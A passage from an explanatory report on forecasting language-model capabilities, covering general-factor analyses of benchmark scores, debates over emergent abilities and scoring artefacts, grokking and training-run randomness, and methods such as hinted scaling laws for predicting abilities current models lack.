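The early studies disagreed about the number of dimensions. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors explained 82 percent of the variation: reasoning, comprehension and text prediction. The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models, so they ran a second analysis with a method better suited to small samples and again found three factors. Instruction tuning, or further training in following instructions, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse text prediction (−0.50). A change in training may therefore improve one ability while damaging another.

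Ilić and Gignac found a single strong general factor. They started with 3,862 models, removed near-copies to leave 591, and compared their scores on 12 tests. The correlations between tests averaged 0.73, well above the human figure, and the general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation. They had expected four narrower abilities beneath it, as in theories of human intelligence, but found only one, a mixture of specialised knowledge and reading. This result conflicts less than it seems to with the three-factor result, because those three factors also correlated with one another, at between 0.22 and 0.51.

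Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, put such dimensions to use in forecasting. Across 77 models from 21 families, the first component explained nearly 80 percent of the variation on standard benchmarks, and the first three explained about 97 percent. They then fitted two relationships:

capability = a × log(training compute) + b

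score on a new task = an S-shaped function of capability

The values of a and b differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same compute. The second relationship is the same for all families, so a forecaster can pool dozens of models instead of relying on the perhaps three to five in a single family.

In the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. They included tasks that other researchers had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and three-digit subtraction. Their capability measures predicted the stronger models' scores accurately, and much better than training compute did. In May 2024 they also published their formulas in advance, and these held up on new models released by September, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. They had similar success with two tests of agents,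 which take actions over many steps, but the only held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one test and GPT-4 on the other.

These forecasts are good evidence against a general claim that bundles are unpredictable. But they cover existing tasks on which weaker models had already been scored, so they help less in predicting an ability that no current model shows.

Later studies have mostly found one large dimension again. It accounted for 75 percent of the variation in scores both on eight tests of Danish (*Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, 2024) and on ten common benchmarks with 156 models (*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, 2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes an index of general capability, found a share of only about half in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). Epoch's benchmarks were newer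 and more varied, and included tests of computer use, video understanding and research-level mathematics.

Epoch AI also found a weaker second dimension, of borderline statistical significance. Models at one end did well on long tasks that involve operating a computer and badly on vision and very hard mathematics. The five models at that end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI. The pattern fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents.

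The large first dimension has two possible explanations. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of them at once. Epoch AI regards the second dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world. If that world is the real one, forecasters should track what developers spend money on, because an ability that loses funding could fall behind while others keep improving.

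### How much of the correlation is an artefact?

Benchmark scores will correlate on almost any set of tests if the models differ greatly in size. In the invented table, the large models D, E and F all average 70, so the general dimension explains none of the differences between them, and any two benchmarks correlate at −0.5 among those three. The 86 percent came entirely from comparing small models with large ones. Real collections have the same weakness. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark with results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), two models that would rank in the same order on nearly any test.

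Krakauer measured how much this matters by removing the trend over time. For each of five benchmarks, he fitted a straight line to the scores of 19 models by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. Most of the general dimension therefore remains after accounting for release date, at least in this small sample.

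Models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) uses scores from 4,395 models on 19 tasks to argue that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for parameter count. When Kearns built parameter count into the statistical model as an influence on several abilities, the fit improved and the dominant factor disappeared. The revised statistical model also predicted scores on unfamiliar tasks better than the method of Ruan and colleagues.

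Size cannot be the whole explanation. Ilić and Gignac found a rank correlation of only 0.62 between models' parameter counts and their general ability, so better data and training methods could also explain much of the variation. If the general factor did follow size closely, that would help forecasters, because developers choose a model's size before they train it.

Shared training data is a harder problem. Most large models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and this alone may give them the same strengths and gaps. The correlation would then persist while developers kept training models in the same way, and could break down when they changed their methods. Krakauer thinks it has begun to break down. The first component explained 92 percent of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77 percent among seven released between April and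 September 2024. He attributes the fall to specialisation, including new architectures and models tuned for code. With seven models in each group, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the difference. Only four later models had scores on enough of the tests, too few to settle the matter.

Krakauer concluded that gains in one ability come at the expense of another, but his evidence is weaker than it looks. After he removed the general component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative. However, subtracting a model's average from its scores forces the remainders to add up to zero, so a strength in one column has to appear as a weakness elsewhere. In the invented table, for example, D is left with −10 for maths, +10 for coding and 0 for reading. With five benchmarks of nearly equal weight, this arithmetic alone would give an average correlation of about −0.25,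 and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

The choice of benchmarks can also inflate the general dimension. With two unrelated tests, the first component explains half the variation in scores. Adding two copies of the first test raises that share to 75 percent, although the models have not changed. Some real batteries are nearly this redundant. The three composites of specialised knowledge that Ilić and Gignac used correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with one another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also reports a first component that explains 75 percent of the variation, and interprets it as a sign that popular benchmarks largely measure the same thing and neglect more basic cognitive tasks.

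Repeated tests of the same skill do not fully explain the general dimension. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other tests, and found a median correlation of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. If repetition were the only cause, the second figure should be much lower. However, the same wide range of release dates affects both figures, and particular pairs of tests can differ sharply. In Krakauer's data, a test of writing short programs and a hard test of general knowledge correlated at just 0.04.

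No statistical correction can account for an ability that nobody tests. Even adding a column for long-term memory to the invented table would leave the general factor as strong as before if all six models scored zero, because a column without variation cannot correlate with anything. This case is realistic, since GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the limits of AI measurement, describes what general capability scores capture as a "propensity to get high scores across benchmarks".

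Epoch AI suggests probing the gap by finding a benchmark of something unusual, on which no model has trained, and checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. If several such benchmarks did, an observer could rely more on that dimension to predict abilities that nobody has measured yet. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model.

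### Forecasting from an uneven profile

Researchers call an ability profile "jagged" when a system is far better at some tasks than at others that people find equally easy. A jagged profile can be perfectly predictable. Suppose that every model's memory score is exactly half its maths score, and that a typical adult scores 80 on both tests. The models' two scores correlate at 1, so a single dimension accounts for all the variation in them. Yet a model that reaches the adult score of 80 in maths will score only 40 in memory, a gap that was predictable from earlier models' scores. A strong general factor among models therefore does not mean that they will reach the human level in every ability at the same time. Forecasting when they will reach it requires human scores on each test.

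The general factor leaves some variation in scores unpredictable, and the amount differs from test to test. In Ilić and Gignac's data, scores on a typical test had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A mathematics composite correlated with the general factor at 0.96, so a forecast from the factor would have a typical error of 20 × √(1 − 0.96²), or about 6 points. For the test with the weakest correlation, 0.64, the error would be about 15 points. The factor accounts for most of the variation overall, but for that one test it would predict scores only a little better than guessing the average.

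These errors matter more when a definition of AGI requires many abilities at once. Suppose a system must score at least 60 on each of ten abilities, and each score differs from its forecast by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the general factor gives a forecast of 60 for every ability, each has an even chance of passing, but the chance that all ten pass is about one in a thousand. That chance rises to 18 percent at a forecast of 70 and 50 percent at 75. If scores rose by 10 points a year, someone who expected AGI when the forecast first reached 60 would expect it about a year and a half before the chance reached 50 percent.

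For a warning about a single dangerous ability, the error is in the opposite direction. With the same spread, a system with a forecast score of 50 has a 16 percent chance of already scoring 60 or more on any given ability. If each of the ten abilities would be dangerous at 60, the chance that at least one has reached that level is 82 percent. An observer who waited for the general score to reach 60 would probably warn too late.

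Both calculations assume that every ability follows the general factor, apart from random error. Memory may not follow it, and any ability that does not needs a separate forecast, even if every benchmark in the table rises together.

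## Checking whether a sudden jump is real

Forecasts from a general factor or a scaling law assume that abilities improve steadily, so they would fail for an ability that appears suddenly. In 2022, researchers published many examples that looked sudden. An analyst who sees a jump has to find out whether the model changed abruptly or only its score did, because someone could have forecast a steady change.

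### The jumps that researchers reported in 2022

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that developers could forecast a language model's loss very accurately but not its specific abilities. One of its examples was three-digit addition by GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes. The versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar rise on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25 percent. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters stayed below 30 percent, while the version with 280 billion scored 60 percent.

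Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a particular day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts. If arithmetic made up one word in 10,000 of the text, halving the loss on it would lower the average loss by about 0.005 percent, too little to notice on the scaling curve.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases and called them emergent abilities. Performance stays close to guessing until models reach some scale, then rises well above that level. GPT-3 began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, but LaMDA, a Google model, needed about 10²³. The threshold therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it.

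One instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be responsible, and proposed a different design. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general type, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it scored above chance. A forecast based on GPT-3's flat results or its developers' explanation would have been wrong.

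### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Suppose that the loss on each token falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows:

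loss = (N / c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then

p = e^(−loss)

and it also rises smoothly. But if the answer has L tokens and earns a mark only when every token is right, the expected score is

score = p^L

provided that errors on different tokens are independent. For an answer with ten steps, the figures are:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of mistakes |
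|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

In the middle column, the score barely changes while the model eliminates three of its five mistakes, then climbs by 49 points while the model eliminates another one and a half. The last column shows steady progress throughout, although both columns are based on the same answers.

Small tests make the effect worse. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. On a test with 100 such problems, it has a 91 percent chance of scoring exactly zero, which would make it look as if it lacks the ability. On a test with 10,000, it would get about ten right. Developers also train few very large models, which leaves wide gaps on the graph where the score rises fastest.

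Multiple-choice tests can also make gradual progress look sudden. A model usually gets the mark if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. When that probability rises from just below that of the leading wrong option to just above it, the mark for the question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score avoids this by adding up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so small improvements change the score.

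Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors are not really independent. If errors clustered so that each answer was entirely right or entirely wrong, the score would equal p and the scoring rule would create no jump. The formula is therefore approximate, and the argument depends on how well it fits real models.

### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they marked answers all or nothing, accuracy on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. They then re-marked the same answers by token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or changes needed to correct an answer, and the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the original marking but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell with answer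 length roughly as the formula predicts.

The same formula helps explain GPT-3's scores on three-digit sums. If we treat each answer as four digits with independent errors, scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent correspond to getting about 32, 53 and 95 percent of digits right. That is still a large improvement, but a much less abrupt one. The experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues is only weak evidence that the improvement is smooth, because their largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. A sharp rise between those two sizes would look the same as a gradual one.

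Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many researchers. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, so this pattern doesn't just reflect a lack of other rules. For LaMDA, whose outputs were available, they replaced the multiple-choice marks with Brier scores, and the jumps disappeared. They also warn that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, a few combinations would look like jumps by chance.

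Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks suddenly seemed able to rebuild images. They created a similar jump in recognising handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a sequence correctly.

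These experiments show that a scoring rule can create the appearance of a jump, and did so in several well-known cases. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper allows that language models could have emergent abilities, and claims only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

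### When only a complete success counts

A smoother metric doesn't always measure what people care about. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person, and a break-in that succeeds at nine of ten stages may achieve nothing. In such cases, the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one, and a jump in it reflects a real change in what the system can do.

The smoother metric is still useful for forecasting, because an analyst can extrapolate the success rate per step and then calculate the chance of completing the task. But small errors in the rate per step become large errors in the chance of completion. Suppose a task has 100 independent steps and the analyst expects the next model to get each one right 99 percent of the time, which gives it a 37 percent chance of completing the task. If the true rate is 98 percent, the chance is 13 percent, and if it is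 99.5 percent, the chance is 61 percent. The outcome could therefore still be a surprise even if the ability improves smoothly and the analyst's forecast for each step is within one percentage point.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated the argument about metrics. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved in small models even while test scores stayed near chance. They considered metrics an incomplete explanation, partly because it did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise. They also noted that many of the jumps were on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer with every step correct. Schaeffer and colleagues' point about multiple-choice marks answers that last objection for LaMDA, but it fails for some multiple-choice tests in later experiments.

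### Loss thresholds

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 language models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 tasks and plotted the scores against loss instead of size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were small with a lot of training or large with less.

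On eight of the tasks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam and two sets of mathematical word problems), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Du and colleagues checked whether this pattern depended on the marking for the two exams, and found that it remained when they used a continuous metric, the probability the model gave to the correct option.

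The Brier score did improve before the threshold, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but this was misleading. With four options, a model that gives each one a probability of 0.25 gets a Brier score of

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

The Brier score is a continuous metric on which lower is better, and a model that is certain of a wrong answer gets 2. A model can improve its score just by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the questions. Du and colleagues found that Brier scores before the threshold were no better than 0.75, which is what a model would get by giving four answer choices equal probability. An analyst who switches to a continuous metric needs to compare the results with what guessing would achieve.

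Knowing the loss at which an ability starts to improve helps with some forecasts. The invented laboratory whose models had losses of 3.00, 2.70 and 2.43 could calculate from its fitted curve that it would reach 2.2 at about 9 × 10²² FLOP. If it already knew that scores on word problems start to improve at that loss, it could predict that its next model, with 10²³ FLOP, would just cross the threshold. But somebody has to train a model past the threshold to discover where it is. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to Du and colleagues' text and their way of dividing it into tokens, so other developers cannot use it directly. The scores climbed gradually once they rose above chance, so an observer who kept testing would have had some warning before they became high.

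### Grokking and hidden progress

The clearest sudden changes occur within a single training run. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on simple mathematical puzzles. Some networks memorised their training examples and did no better than chance on new ones. Long after memorising, they solved the new examples perfectly. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

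In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network. Their networks learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The training set held 30 percent of the possible pairs. A network soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until it had gone through the training set about 10,000 times, then rose to nearly 100 percent. The loss on the other pairs also stayed high for most of that time, so all-or-nothing marking did not cause the delay.

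The finished network treats each number as a rotation around a circle, like the hand of a clock, and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. It does this at a few speeds, or frequencies. Nanda and colleagues used this knowledge to define two hidden progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before the visible jump and are causally connected to it. They measured the network's loss after deleting everything except the key frequencies from its calculation, and again after deleting only those frequencies.

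Both measures changed continuously well before the test score jumped. They showed that the network first memorised the examples, then gradually built the rotation method alongside its memorised answers, and finally discarded those answers because the training procedure penalised large parameters. The test score jumped during this last stage, after the network had already learned the general method.

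So a sharp change in behaviour can have a gradual cause that a suitable measurement would reveal. But Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only after they had analysed a fully trained network and found its key frequencies, so nobody could have used these measures to warn about the first network that grokked. They would be more useful for the next network learning the same task, if it used a similar method.

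Grokking also depends on how researchers set up the training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it in the mathematical tasks where it had seemed typical. The delay is therefore not a fixed property of the ability a network is learning.

### Induction heads

Language models undergo abrupt changes too. Attention heads are components that determine which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If a text contains "the cat sat on the mat" and later "the cat", these induction heads make "sat on the mat" a more likely continuation. The paper argues that they contribute substantially to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt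 without changing its parameters.

In-context learning appears within a short stretch of training, but researchers can calculate its timing in at least one simplified case. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified network and found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length makes the network take about four times as long. The result is for a minimal task and a modified architecture, so it can't be used to predict when a commercial model will gain an ability.

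Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for similar changes in Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability the model gave to the right number stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. At the same time, several attention heads began attending to the relevant earlier numbers.

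To test whether these heads were responsible, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy saved just after the jump and imposed them on the copy saved just before it. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one did, so it had evidently already learned nearly everything it needed except these attention patterns. The saved copies were mostly 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change may have been gradual within that interval. The models were small, with at most 410 million parameters.

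*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports another abrupt change during training. The change appeared at the same point in several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, so a quirk of one scoring rule is unlikely to explain it.

Larger models can be predictable even when abilities jump during training. In the Pythia experiment, bigger models learned the repetition task earlier on average, and a forecaster could use that trend. Many small jumps can also add up to a smooth curve. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis from Michaud and others that language consists of many separate skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. If a model acquires thousands of these skills at different times, its average loss will fall smoothly. But it will still fail a task that requires several particular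 skills until it has learned the last of them, by the same arithmetic as in the bundle of five traits.

### Identical recipes, different results

Even a perfect record of past models may not rule out luck. A number called the seed sets a network's random starting parameters and usually the order of its training data, so two runs with the same recipe but different seeds start with different parameters.

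Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each size of network. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, networks that had learned to handle the longer numbers and networks that had not. By choosing which seeds to plot, the researchers could draw a graph that rose smoothly with network size or one that jumped.

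Training only one model of each size can make a steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose that a successful training run scores 90 and a failed one scores 0, and that 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent of runs succeed at four increasing sizes. The average score rises steadily, from 9 to 27, 54 and 81. But if a laboratory trains one model of each size, the most likely set of scores is 0, 0, 90 and 90, which looks like a sudden jump between the second and third sizes.

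Zhao and colleagues then tried larger language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training dozens from scratch would have cost too much, so they randomised the final layers of existing models and retrained them on a mixture of MMLU questions and news, 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, nearly all the smaller models scored about zero because they could not give an answer in the required form. At 10 percent they split into two clusters, and above 20 percent all of them did about as well as guessing or better. The larger model succeeded consistently at 10 percent.

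The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy, so the scoring method does not explain this variation. But the models' overall training losses formed a single smooth cluster. This casts some doubt on inferring abilities from training loss, as Du and colleagues hope to do, although partly randomised small models may behave differently from normally trained models.

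In the addition task, the cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly once a network had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer. Most runs of that size still failed. The ability did have a minimum size, but it was well below the size at which a typical run succeeded. An observer would therefore have needed many runs at each small size to see the ability coming. Frontier developers usually have only one run at each size, because they can't afford to repeat their largest training runs. Nobody has shown how much results still vary by chance between runs at that scale.

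### What to do when a score jumps

Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example, whose first three models got 0, 1 and 2 out of 100 three-digit sums right, builds a fourth that gets 60. The easiest check is to re-mark the stored answers by counting correct digits. If that count has risen by similar amounts from model to model, the jump comes from the original marking. The ability was forecastable, and the analyst should use the digit count to forecast the next model's performance.

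In this case the share of correct digits may well jump too. With four-digit answers and independent errors, scores of 1, 2 and 60 percent imply that the models got 32, 38 and 88 percent of digits right. All-or-nothing marking would then have exaggerated the jump without creating it. The analyst should also look at the probability that each model gave to the right answer, and compare every metric with the score expected from random guessing.

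Asking more questions would make the low scores more precise. Two right answers out of 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2 to 7 percent. If the third model's true rate were 7 percent, it would be getting about half its digits right, and the last step would look less abrupt. With 10,000 questions, the analyst could estimate a rate of 2 percent to within about 0.3 percentage points. If the longer test shows the small models improving steadily at a low level, the original test was too short to detect this. If they still score at chance, there may be a genuine threshold, although a more sensitive metric could still reveal progress.

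The analyst also needs to check the test's wording. A model may already have known how to add and only now learned to give its answer in the required form, as happened with some of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested on MMLU. It may also have got better at learning from worked examples in the prompt. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), some researchers think that this, together with memory and knowledge of language, accounts for most supposedly emergent abilities. If the jump disappears when the analyst rewords the questions or removes the examples, it does not show that the model suddenly learned arithmetic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends dividing the test into slices. The analyst could separate the sums that require carrying from those that don't, since a jump in only one group would narrow down what the model had learned.

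Repeating the training with other seeds takes more compute, but the amount is manageable for the smaller models. Ten more runs at 10²¹ FLOP would use a tenth of the compute of the fourth model, and ten at 10²² would match it. If three of the ten smaller models can add well, models of that size can already learn the skill, and the right forecast is a probability of success that rises with scale. If none of them can, the success rate at that size could still be as high as about 26 percent, so a handful of failures is weak evidence that a dangerous ability needs a larger model.

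The most demanding check is to look inside the model for precursors. If the laboratory saved copies during training, it can impose attention patterns from later in training on an earlier copy, as Baherwani and colleagues did. If the earlier copy then adds correctly, most of the ability was present before the score changed, and the laboratory can watch for the missing pattern in its next model. A measure of the mechanism that rises smoothly across the four models would be even more useful, because it could give warning before the score changes. Finding no precursor proves much less. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, treats the question of which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms as open, so an analyst who finds nothing may not know where to look.

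## Forecasting an ability that current models do not show

After a score jumps, an analyst can re-mark the answers to look for earlier progress. A developer trying to forecast the jump before training the larger model has less evidence. If the small models get every question wrong, extrapolating from their scores gives a forecast of zero for the larger model too.

### How little a zero says

If a model gets none of 100 independent questions right, its true success rate could still be anything from zero to about 3 percent, by the usual 95 percent standard. A model with a true success rate of 3 percent would get all 100 wrong about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

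Rates within this range lead to very different forecasts. Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the odds of success by seven. If the small model's true rate is 3 percent, a model with 100 times the compute should score about 60 percent. If the true rate is 0.01 percent, the larger model should score about 0.5 percent. If the small model had no successes in 10,000 tries, its true rate could be at most about 0.03 percent, and the highest forecast would fall to about 1.4 percent. Even then, the forecaster would need other evidence for the factor of seven, which can't be estimated from scores that are all zero.

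### Early ways round the problem

OpenAI avoided the zeros when it forecast part of GPT-4's coding ability. For its 2023 technical report on the model, it fitted a curve to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and predicted GPT-4's pass rate on some of the short programming problems in a benchmark called HumanEval. The curve had the form

average of −log(pass rate) = a × compute^(−b)

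and the forecast was accurate. But OpenAI used only problems that every model had solved at least once in a large number of tries, because it could not estimate very low pass rates reliably. The method therefore covered abilities that the small models already had to a slight degree.

The same report included a trend that reversed. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, whatever the outcome. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4, which did well. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse than the models before it.

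Shengding Hu's group tried to measure the low rates directly by sampling answers to each problem until the model succeeded, according to *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). This distinguishes a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts from one that succeeds once in 10,000, but at the lower rate, getting one success on each of 100 problems would take about a million answers.

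A related method counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem in 0.1 percent of attempts has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 1,000. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to such scores for the Pythia models on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They used models trained with less compute to predict the score of the one trained with the most. Forecasts from compute were reliable only when the largest model in the fit used at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute, or about a thirtieth when k was 10,000.

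Allowing more attempts can also change what the score measures. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, first by average success rate and then by success within a fixed number of attempts. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no more agreement than chance, agreement between the two rankings was 0.62 for five attempts and only 0.05 for fifty. The models' average scores were all between 1.7 and 3 percent, so small differences could reorder them. Still, a forecast that a model will succeed at least once in fifty tries may be a poor guide to how often it will succeed on the first.

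In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data from a task, which brought out the ability in models too small to show it otherwise. They then extrapolated from these results to estimate at what size the ability would appear without fine-tuning. In some cases, this predicted whether a model trained with up to four times the compute would have the ability.

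A forecaster can also replace the score with a measure that changes smoothly, such as the probability a model gives to a correct solution. This helps detect progress, but the forecaster still has to convert the result back into a score. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on Delphi, a series of open models that share one training recipe and differ in compute. They predicted the loss on correct solutions from compute, then the score from that loss. With only the small models, their forecast was close to zero at every size, because the second step again meant fitting a curve to scores of zero. Adding stronger models from other developers fixed the second step, but a laboratory planning the most capable model so far would have no stronger models to add. Small errors in the predicted loss also caused large errors in the predicted score, because the target model was at the point where scores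 rise fastest.

Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty, which Rylan Schaeffer and others described in 2024. If a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 2 to 4 percent but raises that of a wrong option from 1 to 5 percent, it gets the question wrong because the wrong option is now more probable. A forecaster would have to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change, and general improvement in the model does not determine that.

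### How often trends hold

Even when small models score above zero, the trend in their scores may not continue in larger models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how benchmark scores change with loss. Scores improved smoothly enough for a simple curve to fit closely on only 18 tasks (39 percent). On the rest, scores got worse as loss improved, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to interpret.

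Measuring the loss on different text could also reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, both groups followed the same curve when the loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the models trained on RedPajama appeared better when the loss was measured on C4 text but worse when it was measured on code.

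Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and Lourie and colleagues highlight three whose trends differed between the two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which gave the models more answer choices. One study showed no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The trend was visible in the other study, which covered a wider range.

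The BoolQ result suggests that some of the irregular trends come from the experiment rather than the ability. The 39 percent figure also describes only one collection of tasks, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that none of them required a model to write out its own answer. The figure is a poor estimate of how often forecasts would fail for abilities such as writing software, but it shows that forecasters need evidence that a trend holds for the particular task and set-up before they rely on it.

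### Making the test easier by a measured amount

Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford deal with the zeros by giving the models hints. In one version of their method, they put the first part of a correct solution in the prompt, and in another they show the whole solution with some words hidden. The hint level, H, is the fraction of the solution that the model can see. At H = 0 the model sees only the original question, and at H = 1 it also sees everything in the solution except the final answer, which the researchers removed so that no model could copy it.

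Hints let small models score above zero. Without hints, the Delphi models stayed near the bottom of the scale on GSM8K until their training compute reached 10²² FLOP. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP scored more than 7 percent. Scores rose smoothly with both the amount of help and training compute.

Invented scores for two small models show how this can produce a forecast:

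| Training compute | Half the solution shown | Whole solution shown |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 5% | 50% |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 18% | 82% |

The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Scores of 5, 18, 50 and 82 percent correspond to log-odds of about −3, −1.5, 0 and 1.5. Showing the other half of the solution therefore adds 3, and a tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5.

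The forecast for a model with 10²³ FLOP and no hint starts from the 10²¹ model that sees half the solution, whose log-odds of success are −1.5. Two tenfold increases in compute add 3, and removing the half-solution subtracts 3, if each half is worth the same. This gives −1.5 again, or a score of 18 percent. Without hints, the two small models would score about 0.2 and 1 percent, which would be hard to distinguish from zero on a test of 100 questions.

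The law that van Adrichem and colleagues fit works in the same way but allows for scores that level off:

score = L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

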